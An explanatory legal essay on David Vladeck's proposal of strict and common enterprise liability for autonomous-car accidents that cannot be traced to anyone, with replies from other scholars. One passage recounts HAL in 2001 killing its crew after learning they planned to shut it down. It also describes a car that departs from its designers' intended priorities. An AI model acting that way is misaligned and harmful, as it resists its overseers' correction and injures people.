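# David Vladeck's "Machines Without Principals" and the case for strict liability

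## The 2014 essay and the accidents existing law can handle

David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) is an essay in American law about who should pay when a machine that acts on its own injures someone. It appeared in the *Washington Law Review* (volume 89, page 117), in a symposium issue on artificial intelligence and the law. Vladeck is a law professor at Georgetown University. He spent nearly thirty years as a litigator at Public Citizen, the consumer group Ralph Nader founded, and from 2009 to 2012 he directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices. His running example is the driverless car, which in 2014 meant Google's test vehicles with a person still behind the wheel.

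Vladeck proposes strict liability, which requires no proof that anyone failed to take care, for accidents in which no human is to blame. But he expects such accidents to be rare and spends much of the essay arguing that existing law can handle the rest.

### The rules he starts from

Most lawsuits over car accidents rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. The cyclist has to show that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

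Under vicarious liability, one party can be liable for another's carelessness. If a bakery employs someone to drive its delivery van, the bakery is the principal and the driver is its agent, who acts on its behalf and under its control. If the driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while making deliveries, the bakery is liable too, even if it hired and supervised the driver carefully. But if the driver has an accident while taking the van to the beach for the afternoon, the bakery is not liable, because the trip served no purpose of the bakery's.

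Vladeck's title comes from that limit. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, kills four of the five people aboard. Vladeck argues that by turning on the crew, HAL arguably stopped being anyone's agent and became a machine without a principal.

Someone injured because of a problem with the car can sue under product liability law, but has to show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specifications, such as a cracked brake line in one car. A design defect is present in every car of a model, such as a fuel tank placed where a rear-end collision will rupture it. An information or warning defect is a failure to tell buyers something they need to know, such as that the automatic braking stops working in heavy snow. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took care in the factory. Design defects are harder to judge because courts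 have to decide what the design should have been.

Sometimes nobody can find what went wrong. Under the rule of res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may still treat the accident as evidence of fault or defect if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without one. If the steering wheel of a week-old car comes off in the driver's hands, the jury can infer a defect without knowing which bolt failed. Vladeck notes that this inference is limited. The plaintiff still has to show that defects ordinarily cause that kind of failure, and a truly strange failure may not qualify.

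### Tools and autonomous machines

Vladeck regards the machines of 2014, however sophisticated, as tools. Their behavior comes from what people designed or programmed into them, and a person can usually override them. He mentions the da Vinci surgical robot, which had already led to a good deal of litigation. Plaintiffs sued the people and companies involved with the robot, and nobody claimed that the robot was liable. Similarly, an aircraft autopilot holds a course mostly without regard to other traffic, so the pilots have a duty to stay alert. With semi-autonomous machines like these, an identifiable person or company is responsible for whatever happens, so he sees no reason to change the rules.

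For Vladeck, a fully autonomous machine acts without direct human instruction, using information it gathers itself, in situations its makers may not have foreseen. A machine qualifies if its programming does not determine in advance what it will do in every situation, even if it lacks consciousness or superhuman intelligence.

Vladeck then divides the accidents such machines will cause by whether they can be traced to human error. If a bad design, a faulty part or a missing warning caused the injury, he thinks applying product liability law is "straightforward", and that courts should treat the autonomous car like any other machine, except perhaps by holding it to a higher standard of care. He thinks existing law is inadequate only when the accident cannot be traced to a human at all. To simplify the analysis, he assumes that the person in the driver's seat plays no part in the driving.

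### Mrs. Arnold and the driverless car

The suggestion of a higher standard comes from *Arnold v. Reuther*, a 1957 decision of the Louisiana Court of Appeal. On a rainy afternoon in January 1954, Elfriede Arnold, holding a newspaper over her hat, hurried into Burgundy Street in New Orleans while the other pedestrians waited. Henry Reuther had just turned in from Canal Street at about 15 miles an hour, and either his car hit her or she walked into it. (Vladeck mistakenly has her crossing Canal Street, but this doesn't affect his point.) Her lawyers conceded that she had been careless but argued that Reuther had the last clear chance to avoid her. They calculated that an alert driver could have stopped with two or three feet to spare. The court rejected this argument and found Reuther not liable. The judge wrote that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second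 to react.

Vladeck treats this as an early judicial look at the standard of care for autonomous cars, which is a generous reading, because the judge was excusing a man and did not consider what the owner or maker of a machine would owe. Still, Vladeck fairly infers that if human frailty was the excuse, it does not cover a car without that frailty. He predicts that the first court to hear a driverless-car case will compare the car with other driverless cars and with its manufacturer's specifications, and will give little weight to what a reasonable human would have done.

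Vladeck then reimagines the accident with a driverless car, traveling at perhaps 20 miles an hour with nothing broken. He gives two versions, which involve two distances. The first is how far away the car is when it detects Mrs. Arnold. The second is an industry standard for how much room a car needs to brake or steer clear, so a smaller figure means better cars.

In scenario one, the car detects her at 15 feet, and the standard is to avoid anything detected at 12. The car hit her despite having three feet more than it should have needed. In scenario two, the car detects her only at 12 feet and the standard is 15, so most driverless cars, perhaps all, would have hit her. At 20 miles an hour, a car covers three feet in about a tenth of a second. The Louisiana court refused to rest a verdict on such split-second arithmetic when the driver was human, but a case about a machine that measures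 distances depends mostly on it.

Since nothing was broken, Mrs. Arnold has to argue that the design was defective. American courts have two main tests for this, both from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law. Under the consumer expectations test, from the Restatement (Second) of 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than a buyer with ordinary knowledge would expect. Jurors largely rely on their own sense of what people expect. Under the risk-utility test, from the Restatement (Third) of 1998, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Deciding whether a design is reasonable involves weighing its costs against its benefits. Suppose better sensors and brakes would add $400 to the cost of each car and spare one pedestrian a serious injury for every 10,000 cars sold.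 The jury would have to decide whether avoiding each injury is worth $4 million.

Mrs. Arnold probably wins scenario one on either test. Consumers reasonably expect a car to do at least as well as the industry standard, and this one did worse. On risk-utility she hardly needs to propose an alternative design, because other manufacturers are already selling it. The market has weighed the cost of a 12-foot standard and accepted it. Vladeck thinks the burden of proof would probably shift to the manufacturer, which would still have defenses. (He does not work through the obvious one, her own carelessness.)

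Scenario two is much harder for her. Under the consumer expectations test, she can point to publicity, including forecasts that driverless cars will end accidents, and ask the jury to find that people expected better than 15 feet. Industry custom does not bind the jury, since a whole industry can lag behind what is possible. But people's expectations come mostly from the products they know and what manufacturers tell them. Vladeck finds it "a stretch" that consumers would have formed a reasonable expectation about a pedestrian who darts into the road. A judge might also overturn a verdict in her favor, because the California Supreme Court suggested in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test is unsuitable for cases that depend on complicated design questions.

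The risk-utility test is also hard for her to meet. She has to prove that cutting the distance from 15 feet to 12 was feasible and worth the money, which means hiring an engineer and probably an economist whose testimony can hold up against the manufacturer's experts. Those experts would have a good argument, because stopping from 20 miles an hour in 12 feet, with no delay at all, takes a deceleration of about 1.1 g. That is around or beyond what ordinary tires can manage on a dry road, let alone in New Orleans rain.

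How difficult Mrs. Arnold's position is depends on the state. In a footnote, Vladeck quotes the California rule from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), under which a plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. He does not apply this rule to scenario two. It would spare Mrs. Arnold the burden of proof on risks and benefits, though she might still need expert witnesses.

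Vladeck counts scenario two among the accidents that existing law can handle, although the pedestrian who ran into the road may well receive no compensation. He means that familiar rules place the loss on someone identifiable, and here that may be the pedestrian herself. This position is coherent but a little at odds with his remark that the experts might be dauntingly expensive for an individual plaintiff, because courts don't hear a claim that nobody can afford to bring, whatever the rules are.

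A broken part would make the victim's case easier to prove. If the radar had failed before the accident, an engineer could compare it with the manufacturer's specification, and liability would follow. Some states let a plaintiff proceed even without a visible flaw, on proof that a component malfunctioned, provided that the owner had used and maintained it properly and nobody had altered it. Such a claim can fail if something else could have caused the accident. In *Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the autopilot in a military cargo plane that crashed, finding it equally credible that the crew had loaded the plane badly. Defective software is harder to sue over because courts have generally treated code as a service, which product liability doesn't cover. Vladeck thinks this is changing, and in any case the victim can sue the carmaker, which can try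 to recover from its software supplier.

### The Toyota cases

His example of that change is also his main evidence that the law can handle accidents whose cause nobody finds. Vladeck cites more than 60,000 complaints from owners of certain Toyota and Lexus cars that the cars sped up by themselves and would not stop. Engineers had theories but, on his account, could not identify a specific defect. He argues that when a product fails with some frequency and in a common pattern, courts can reasonably infer a defect anyway, by the logic of res ipsa loquitur. He offers as proof a $1.3 billion class settlement, a $3 million verdict in Oklahoma, and Toyota's later move to settle 400 injury cases.

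The settlement figure depends on what one counts. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2013), described $500 million in cash, brake-override installations worth about $400 million, a repair program worth over $475 million, and $30 million for safety research and education, which total roughly $1.4 billion. Insurance Journal's *Toyota Acceleration Case Settlement Gets Final OK* (2013), which Vladeck cites, gives the plaintiffs' lawyers' valuation of more than $1.6 billion, while the journalist Amy Martyn, in *Toyota settlements in sudden acceleration cases echo previous safety scandals*, puts it at $1.1 billion. The $1.3 billion figure is within this range. The settlement covered economic losses such as lower resale value and did not resolve injury claims.

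Toyota faced nearly 400 injury suits according to Claims Journal (2013), and more than 300 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toyota looks to settle sudden-acceleration lawsuits*. Vladeck writes that Toyota had decided not to contest liability, which is wrong, or at least badly put, because Toyota had won three trials before it lost in Oklahoma. According to Martyn, Toyota settled 537 death and serious-injury claims from 2014 to about 2019 on confidential terms, without admitting liability. These settlements are weak evidence of what courts would have held, because companies settle for many reasons. Vladeck himself suggests that Toyota may have wanted to avoid the cost of litigating.

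The Oklahoma verdict is a worse fit. Vladeck has the amount right. The Los Angeles Times, in *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013), reported $3 million in compensatory damages for a 2007 Camry crash that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger. But Vladeck says the jury applied res ipsa loquitur because the plaintiffs could not isolate a cause, while the newspaper reported a finding that electronic defects caused the crash. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had examined Toyota's source code and written a report of more than 800 pages on its flaws. His account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) describes the verdict as a decision about multiple defects in the engine software. The jury still had to infer that those flaws were at work on the day of the crash, but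 it had far more evidence than a pattern of complaints.

Some of the acceleration had known causes. In March 2014, the month the essay came out, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a $1.2 billion penalty against Toyota for concealing two mechanical ones, floor mats that trapped the gas pedal and pedals that stuck (*Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*). Whether the electronics could also be responsible remained in dispute. NASA engineers had reported in 2011 that they found no evidence that the electronics caused large accelerations.

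A better authority for Vladeck's point is a ruling he quotes only in a footnote, the California district court's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013). Ida St. John testified that her Camry shot forward after she took her foot off the brake at a stop sign. She said that braking did nothing before the car hit a brick column at a school. Toyota asked Judge James Selna to throw the case out because her side could not name a precise defect. Applying Georgia law, he dismissed the manufacturing and negligence claims but let the design claim go to a jury. If jurors believed that she had not pressed the wrong pedal, they could infer a design defect from circumstantial evidence, including expert testimony about bug-prone code and at least two safer alternative designs.

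Selna considered it important that the Camry's software kept no record of its own failures. If it had kept one, he wrote, the lack of any identified failure would have supported Toyota. The manufacturer of a driverless car could not use Toyota's preferred explanation, that the driver pressed the wrong pedal. But Vladeck expects such a car to monitor its own performance continually, and a complete log showing no failure would be evidence in the manufacturer's favor.

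## Vladeck's proposal for accidents no one can be blamed for

If a clean log makes a defect hard to prove and no human was careless, the victim has little hope of winning a lawsuit against anyone. Vladeck proposes a new rule for this kind of accident, starting with a discussion of HAL.

### HAL's frolic

In the film, two astronauts plan to shut HAL down if it is wrong about a failing antenna. HAL reads their lips and kills four of the crew. Vladeck asks what would happen if the survivor, Dave, returned to Earth and demanded compensation for the deaths.

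If bad programming explained the killings, HAL's creators would almost certainly be liable under existing law. But suppose they had programmed HAL not to harm humans, and it learned to defy that rule as an unforeseen byproduct of being able to think. Dave might then argue that HAL was somebody's agent and that its principal should pay. Vladeck answers that a principal isn't liable for what an agent does on a "frolic and detour", such as when a bakery's driver takes the van to the beach, and that HAL "plainly detoured".

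Dave can't sue HAL either, because HAL isn't a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties, own assets and be a defendant. Vladeck quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote in a 1984 case about a robotic pitching machine that "robots cannot be sued". He adds that this is not completely accurate, since a court can hear a suit against an object as property. But in such a suit Dave could normally recover no more than HAL's value as a used computer.

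Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law* quotes a more domestic example from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. A hybrid car that teaches itself to run efficiently learns to start every day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in, so it runs its gasoline engine to charge. If the garage is attached to a house, the exhaust could kill the family. Calo says "there's no perpetrator", because nobody intended this behavior.

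The frolic rule fits these machines less well than Vladeck thinks. Under the Restatement of Agency, which he quotes, employees leave the scope of their employment when they act independently and don't mean to serve any purpose of the employer. HAL tells Dave that the plan to disconnect it jeopardizes the mission, so it seems to be doing something terrible for the sake of the job. Calo's car was getting ready for the morning drive, as its owners would have wanted. One could therefore keep the agency relationship and make the principal pay. Huberman (2021) takes this approach in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, treating such machines as legal agents and holding whoever deploys them vicariously liable.

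### The car that braked gently

Vladeck then applies the problem to driving. Mrs. Arnold again darts in front of a driverless car, which is programmed to avoid hitting a human at all costs. The car can turn sharply into a brick wall, which would probably spare her. Or it can brake hard, but it might not stop in time, and the car behind might hit it. The engineers wanted it to turn into the wall because they had judged it sturdy enough to protect the people inside. Instead, the car brakes gently, avoiding the wall and a collision with the car behind but injuring Mrs. Arnold.

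Vladeck regards this as a more benign form of the HAL problem. The car has adapted its instructions to circumstances its makers did not foresee, and may have picked up values they never tried to give it. He thinks a machine that sets its own priorities "may become something other than an agent", and the law does not yet define what that might be.

On his account, product liability law does little better. He rules out a manufacturing defect because the car's mechanical features worked perfectly, which leaves Mrs. Arnold with a design claim. The consumer expectations test is unlikely to help her, since jurors have no ordinary experience of a car choosing between a wall and a pedestrian. Under the risk-utility test, she would probably have to prove that some other design would have prevented a one-off event at a reasonable cost. She can't argue that a human driver is the better design, because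 human drivers had such a poor record. In 2011 the United States had more than 5.3 million crashes and 32,000 road deaths. Res ipsa loquitur doesn't help her either, because this failure is too strange.

Vladeck also thinks jurors might approve of what the car did. He describes it as "swift and decisive action to minimize the harm to Mrs. Arnold", which is odd because the car braked gently when it could have braked hard. Her lawyer would ask why it didn't brake hard, and a jury could follow that question without an economist's help, so her design claim looks somewhat better than he allows.

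### Strict liability for a small class of accidents

Vladeck's proposal covers only inexplicable accidents, ones that nobody can reasonably trace to a defect or to human fault. He wants courts to impose strict liability for these accidents, "completely uncoupled from notions of fault", without a risk-utility test or anything else that would reintroduce negligence.

The case for strict liability often depends on an activity being unusually dangerous. A company that dynamites a hillside pays for damage to neighbors' houses, however careful it was, because blasting is dangerous even when done well. Vladeck can't use this argument, since he expects driverless cars to be far safer than the cars they replace. Huberman, who also worries about harm that nobody can trace to a human wrong, agrees with him on this point. Vladeck instead describes his rule as a form of "court-compelled insurance".

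Vladeck wants victims to keep their right to sue, which separates his proposal from no-fault car insurance, a system that became popular in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. As Vladeck defines it, a no-fault system replaces lawsuits with mandatory insurance and closes the courts to injured people. He thinks these systems haven't worked as their designers hoped. He does mention one compensation fund as similar to his idea, the federal program for children injured by vaccines. A tax on vaccines pays for the program, and families who find its offer inadequate can still go to court.

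Vladeck gives four policy reasons for his rule. One is that people hurt through no fault of their own shouldn't have to bear the loss, even when nobody can explain what caused the accident. The principle is appealing, but negligence law often departs from it. If a healthy driver has a sudden, unforeseeable seizure and hits a cyclist, the cyclist usually can't recover damages from the driver.

Mrs. Arnold is also an odd example of the principle, because she ran into the road. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study of mock jurors by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), explains that American states differ in how they treat careless victims. A victim who was 30% at fault for a $100,000 injury recovers $70,000 under comparative negligence and nothing under contributory negligence. Vladeck doesn't say whether a rule that doesn't depend on fault would still take Mrs. Arnold's into account.

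Another reason is cost-spreading. The companies behind the car can absorb the loss or build it into the price, and a pedestrian can't. Suppose one car in 100,000 causes an inexplicable injury costing $1 million. Covering it would add $10 to the price of each car, and the buyers, who benefit from the technology, would pay it.

Vladeck also wants to reduce litigation costs. He argues that the cost of suing over products rises even faster than their complexity, and that the money would do more good if it went to injured people instead of lawyers and experts.

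Finally, he thinks companies will innovate more readily under a predictable rule than under one that depends on a "quixotic search" for fault. But Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, concluded that manufacturers' potential liabilities under ordinary tort law and federal regulation "would not be overly uncertain". And if inexplicable accidents are as rare as Vladeck expects, uncertainty about them can't be discouraging much investment.

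### Who pays a $1 million judgment

The manufacturer is the obvious company to charge, since it sets the price of the car and can include an insurance premium in it. But Vladeck worries about making it pay alone, because other companies often supply the sensors and driving software, which may be the parts most prone to undetectable failure. If those companies never pay for inexplicable accidents, they have less reason to improve their products. He thinks charging the owner, who did nothing wrong, would be unfair, though he allows that cheap mandatory insurance for owners may be the simplest answer if accidents become rare enough.

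His solution is common enterprise liability, which he adapts from the Federal Trade Commission, his former employer. The commission uses the doctrine against frauds run through related companies. If the companies share managers and offices, mix their funds or advertise together, a court can treat them as one enterprise and make them jointly and severally liable, so each can owe the victims' whole loss.

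A carmaker and its radar supplier are nothing like the companies in the FTC cases. They usually have separate owners, offices and bank accounts, and they haven't defrauded anyone. Vladeck admits that he is departing substantially from the doctrine. In his version, companies that worked toward the common end of making a driverless car must pay even though none of them did wrong. Yet he justifies borrowing the doctrine by saying it requires only that the parties "engaged in wrongdoing" in pursuit of a common aim, and an inexplicable accident involves no such wrongdoing. He is really borrowing joint and several liability from the FTC cases, and he has to justify it with his policy reasons.

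He also distinguishes his idea from an older theory of enterprise liability, which holds a whole industry liable. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court in New York was willing to hold the makers of blasting caps collectively liable for injuries to children when nobody could tell which company's cap had exploded. The California Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). In both cases the defendants were competitors, and it was unclear which of them had made the product. Mrs. Arnold knows which car hit her, but not which of the companies behind that car, if any, is responsible for what it did. Vladeck would hold only those companies liable.

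Leaving her own carelessness aside, suppose her injuries come to $1 million and the car was built by a carmaker, a sensor supplier and a software firm. Under existing law, she gets nothing if the court refuses to infer a defect. If the court infers one, the carmaker owes her the whole $1 million. It could try to recover part of that from the other two firms, but it would need evidence that their components were defective, and it has none when the accident is inexplicable.

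Under Vladeck's rule, she can collect the $1 million from any of the three companies, but only once. The company that paid would then presumably ask the other two to pay their shares. The table is based on an equal split of the loss.

| Who is insolvent | Existing law, if the court infers a defect in the car | Vladeck's rule, with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The carmaker pays $1 million | Each company ends up paying about $333,000 |
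| The software firm | The carmaker pays $1 million | The carmaker and the sensor supplier pay $500,000 each |
| The carmaker | Mrs. Arnold gets little or nothing | The sensor supplier and the software firm pay $500,000 each |

The rule helps her most when the carmaker is insolvent, which is more likely with a start-up than with Toyota. It is hardest on the supplier, which might owe half a million dollars for an accident that nobody has connected with its sensors.

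Vladeck gives no formula for the final split, so equal shares are only an assumption. A court could instead divide the loss by each company's contribution to the price of the car. If the sensors made up 5% of the price, the supplier's share would fall to $50,000 when everyone is solvent. The companies would probably settle the split by contract before any accident. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that developers and deployers of AI systems can negotiate over who bears the risk. But a large carmaker could use its bargaining power to push the whole cost onto a small supplier, and then the loss wouldn't be spread at all.

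State law is a bigger obstacle. Some states have replaced joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own percentage of fault. Others keep it only for defendants whose share of fault is above a threshold, often 50% or 51%. In an inexplicable accident, nobody was at fault, so there are no percentages to apply. Courts would have to work around those rules or persuade legislatures to change them, which makes a purely judicial reform harder than Vladeck suggests.

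### The car as policyholder

Vladeck offers an alternative to what he calls the "legal fiction" of holding companies liable without any sign of fault. The law could make the car a legal person, as it has done with corporations, and let Mrs. Arnold sue it. His Georgetown colleague Lawrence Solum had explored legal personhood for artificial intelligence in 1992.

Vladeck explains in a footnote that state law would require, as a condition of sale, enough insurance to cover any likely liability. The manufacturer, its suppliers and the buyer might all pay into a pool for the premiums, but the car would hold the policy. It couldn't operate without valid insurance, and a "kill switch" might disable it if the policy lapsed. Vladeck likes that owners would contribute, since this spreads the cost over more people. The car would also become its own principal, so it would no longer be a machine without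 one.

Personhood gives Mrs. Arnold a defendant, but she still needs a reason why it should pay. If a court asked whether the car had taken reasonable care, she might well lose, because Vladeck himself calls gentle braking an "objectively reasonable choice". So personhood would need to come with strict liability, and in that case requiring the companies to carry insurance could achieve most of the same result. The car would also have few assets beyond its insurance policy. If the policy paid at most $300,000 and Mrs. Arnold won $1 million, she would have to recover the other $700,000 from the value of the damaged car.

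### Problems inside the argument

Vladeck concedes that the accidents his rule is meant for may prove to be "the null set", because courts can infer a defect when a failure recurs in a common pattern. Driverless cars make such patterns more likely because thousands of them may run the same software, so whatever made one car brake gently could do the same in another. If no accidents fall into this class, the proposal would be unimportant, though that wouldn't make it wrong.

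Vladeck is also unclear about whether his rule still involves a defect. Early in the essay he writes that the "only feasible approach" is to infer a defect from the accident, even when there is compelling evidence that there was none, and he calls this a restatement of res ipsa loquitur. Later he wants to separate liability from fault. These are different rules, because a defendant can normally rebut an inference. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a case he cites, a passenger was hurt when a plane suddenly descended, possibly because of a faulty autopilot. The court inferred negligence but allowed the airline to escape liability by showing that the autopilot wasn't the cause, or that the cause was something it couldn't have prevented. A carmaker whose log showed no malfunction would try the same defense.

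If no evidence can rebut the inference, it is strict liability, and the mention of a defect adds nothing. This reading fits the rest of the essay better. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, read the proposal as inferring liability from bad outcomes, and call it practical but "slightly doctrinally inconsistent". One could also argue for a more generous version of the ordinary inference. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, quotes the torts scholar William Prosser's view that negligence may be inferred even when an accident is "more or less a mystery". If courts agreed, fewer accidents would need Vladeck's rule.

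The gentle-braking car may have a manufacturing defect, which is a more awkward problem for Vladeck. In a footnote, he quotes the Restatement's definition, under which a product has such a defect when it "departs from its intended design". He also writes that the car did not act as its designers intended. On a plain reading, this is a manufacturing defect, so existing law can handle his main example.

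A carmaker would reply that the definition is about the product, not its behavior. The car left the factory with the same parts and code as every other car of its model, and it was designed to learn. If it learned to brake gently after the sale, it may not have been defective when it was sold. This argument is reasonable, and a court might accept it, but Vladeck doesn't make it. He considers only mechanical features, as if software couldn't depart from a design.

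Showing that an accident belongs in this class could also be expensive. Before Mrs. Arnold can use the simpler rule, somebody may have to establish that there was no defect and no human fault, which takes the same experts and code examination that Vladeck wants to avoid paying for. Chan (2022), in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, discusses a similar scheme for medical AI, in which a panel of experts would first have to rule out a hardware failure. Chan worries that this step could take a lot of time and money and make patients less certain to recover compensation.

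Courts could reduce the problem by presuming that an accident is inexplicable unless the company proves otherwise. Vladeck leaves some room for this when he applies his rule where assigning fault is "impossible or impracticable". If the company proved that a part was defective, Mrs. Arnold would still win under existing law. But if it proved that the car did what its engineers intended and that the design was reasonable, she would lose, as she probably does in scenario two, where the car meets the industry standard and hits her anyway. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to argue that it fully understands the accident, while Mrs. Arnold would have one to argue that nobody could.

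It is hard to see why this should matter so much. She is as careless in scenario two as in the gentle-braking case, her experts would be as expensive, and the companies could spread the loss as easily. If redress, cost-spreading and cheaper litigation justify paying her when the car doesn't work as designed, they also justify it when the car does. The one clear difference is that the gentle-braking car didn't do what its makers designed it to do, which sounds like a defect.

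## The reply that fault or a responsible company can still be found

If the gentle-braking car seems defective, a court could find it defective and make the manufacturer pay under existing law. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey argues that courts can handle nearly every robot accident this way. He lists Vladeck among the scholars who would give up on fault because robots are too complicated, and complains that Vladeck discusses the merits of res ipsa loquitur "only to abruptly dismiss" it. This is a little unfair, since Vladeck relies on the doctrine for the Toyota cases and drops it only for accidents too strange to support an inference.

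### Judging a car by what it does

Casey thinks courts can judge a neural network the way they judge a human driver. Nobody can explain exactly how a brain decides that a gap in traffic is wide enough, but courts don't need neuroscientists to decide whether a driver was negligent. They compare what the driver did with traffic laws, road signs and rules of thumb. A driver who runs a red light is negligent regardless of what happened in the brain. For neural networks, courts can use performance measures and road tests designed for machines.

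Casey also thinks driverless cars make fault easier to find. An autonomous car has to sense its surroundings to drive, so it produces a detailed record of its own movements and everything near it. Investigators can use that record to reconstruct an accident and judge whether the car drove badly, without reading its code. Casey compares the code to the warehouse in *Byrne v. Boadle*, the 1863 English case that gave res ipsa loquitur its name. A barrel of flour fell out of the warehouse onto a passerby, and the court let him argue negligence from the fall alone, though he had no evidence of what had gone wrong inside.

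One of Casey's examples is the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, who was using his Tesla's driver-assistance system when the car hit a truck. The truck driver's account implied that Brown was doing more than 85 miles an hour. The car's data showed that he was doing 74 and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when he should have.

Casey admits some accidents will have no clear cause. If a driverless car injures a pedestrian and nobody can say why, he would let her rely on the inference that the manufacturer was at fault, which gives the manufacturer a reason to produce any evidence that clears it. If it has none, the jury can make it pay. He expects unexplained collisions between two robots to be extremely rare, and thinks the companies could settle those losses among themselves.

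Vladeck's side can answer that a company may rebut an inference of fault. If its engineers persuade the jury that braking gently was sensible, Mrs. Arnold gets nothing. In most states, the jury may also decline to infer fault even if the company offers no explanation. Vladeck's rule would pay her in both situations. But where the company has no explanation and the jury infers fault, Casey and Vladeck reach the same result, so they disagree about fewer accidents than Casey suggests.

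### Nilsson v. General Motors

Casey's main case study is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, was driving itself at 12 miles an hour in the center lane of Oak Street when it began to move left into a gap between two vehicles. Oscar Nilsson, riding a motorcycle between the center and right lanes at about 17 miles an hour, moved up into the space the car was leaving. Then a minivan ahead slowed, the gap on the left started to close, and the car returned to the center lane. It hit Nilsson, who fell and injured his neck and shoulder.

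A safety driver was behind the wheel, but the car gave no warning or signal that it needed help, so Casey treats the crash as truly automated. Nilsson sued GM in January 2018, alleging that the car had driven negligently rather than that it had a product defect. Casey thinks this was probably the first such accusation against a robot in an American court.

No court decided whether it was right. GM settled by early June, according to the BBC's *GM settles self-driving legal action with California biker* (2018), and The Drive's *GM and Motorcyclist Struck by Cruise Test Vehicle Settle Lawsuit* reported that neither side admitted fault. The police report had blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it wasn't safe, though the police didn't ticket him.

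The case supports part of Casey's argument. Nilsson could describe what the car did wrong without mentioning its software, and he got a settlement despite the police report. But the two sides largely agreed about what had happened. They disagreed about whether a careful driver would have moved back into the lane, which the car's data couldn't show.

Casey's broader evidence is also weaker than it looks. He counts at least 120 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California between 2014 and September 2018, 86 of them in autonomous mode. He writes that blame and compensation were successfully allocated every time, with the automated system at fault in two. In the examples he describes, human drivers ran into the back of an autonomous car at a stop sign or traffic light. Vladeck would leave those cases to existing law. The crash reports also come from the manufacturers, which have an interest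 in how they describe an accident.

### Abbott's negligence test

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) wants to move away from strict liability, unlike Vladeck. He argues that a manufacturer already faces something close to strict liability when its machine injures someone, while a human who causes the same injury is liable only if negligent. He thinks this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines.

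Suppose human taxi drivers injure ten people over some distance, four of them through negligence. Robotaxis covering the same distance injure five, and a careful human would have avoided one of those injuries. At $100,000 per injury, the taxi company owes $400,000 for its drivers' negligence. Under strict liability, the robotaxi company owes $500,000, even though its cars injured half as many people.

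Abbott would let the supplier avoid strict liability by showing that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. A court would then judge the machine's act as if a person had done it, without examining its design. The supplier would still pay if the act was negligent. In this example it would owe $100,000, so it would have a strong reason to automate and some reason to keep improving the machine.

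The size of this incentive depends on how many of the human drivers' accidents result from negligence. Abbott cites a figure that 94% of crashes involve human error. Error isn't the same as negligence, but if negligence caused nine of the ten injuries in the example, the human drivers' company would owe $900,000. The robotaxis would then be cheaper even under strict liability.

Abbott and Casey also disagree about current law. Casey calls strict products liability a "zombie" because most states judge a design by whether it was reasonable, much as they would in a negligence case. If he is right, there is much less strict liability for Abbott to remove.

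Vladeck's side has a good answer about Mrs. Arnold. If a court compared a driverless car with a reasonable person, the manufacturer would benefit from the allowance for human reaction time that saved Henry Reuther. Abbott partly deals with this, because he expects computers to become the standard for human drivers once they are safer and practical to use, and eventually for other computers too. Vladeck would compare driverless cars with each other from the first case. He can also say that the strict liability he proposes covers too few accidents to discourage anyone from building a safer car.

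*Just Strict Liability*, a Cardozo Law Review article, goes further by arguing that people owe each other a kind of care that they stop providing when they hand a task to a machine that can't perceive or act as a human would. Even if handing over the task is reasonable, on this view the person who does it owes compensation for any harm that results. This would justify paying Mrs. Arnold, but also many people whose accidents can be explained, so it supports a much wider rule than Vladeck's.

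### The company as principal or driver

Huberman's starting point is closer to Vladeck's. He accepts that a learning machine may cause an injury that nobody can trace to careless design or use, because its behavior depends partly on what it has encountered since it left its makers. Under ordinary tort law, the victim would bear the loss, much as if the injury had come from a natural event.

Huberman wants to fix this without giving up corrective justice, the theory that tort law requires whoever is responsible for a wrong to repair the loss it caused. He uses the model of vicarious liability, putting the machine in the place of the bakery's delivery driver and whoever deployed it in the place of the bakery. The machine can then commit a wrong on the deployer's behalf without being a legal person.

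Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, uses the same analogy with employers and employees and describes the human principal's liability as strict. That word can mislead, because an employer can be liable without having done anything wrong, but normally only if the employee did something wrong.

The same requirement limits Huberman's proposal, which covers "tortious harm" that a machine causes in the course of its deployment. If gentle braking was reasonable, as Vladeck thinks, the harm was not tortious and the deployer is not liable. Huberman's approach helps Mrs. Arnold only if she can show that the car drove badly, though she no longer has to show that any human did. It also puts the loss on the deployer, which for a robotaxi is presumably the company running the service. For a privately owned car, the deployer might be the owner, and Vladeck thought it unfair to make the owner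 bear the loss.

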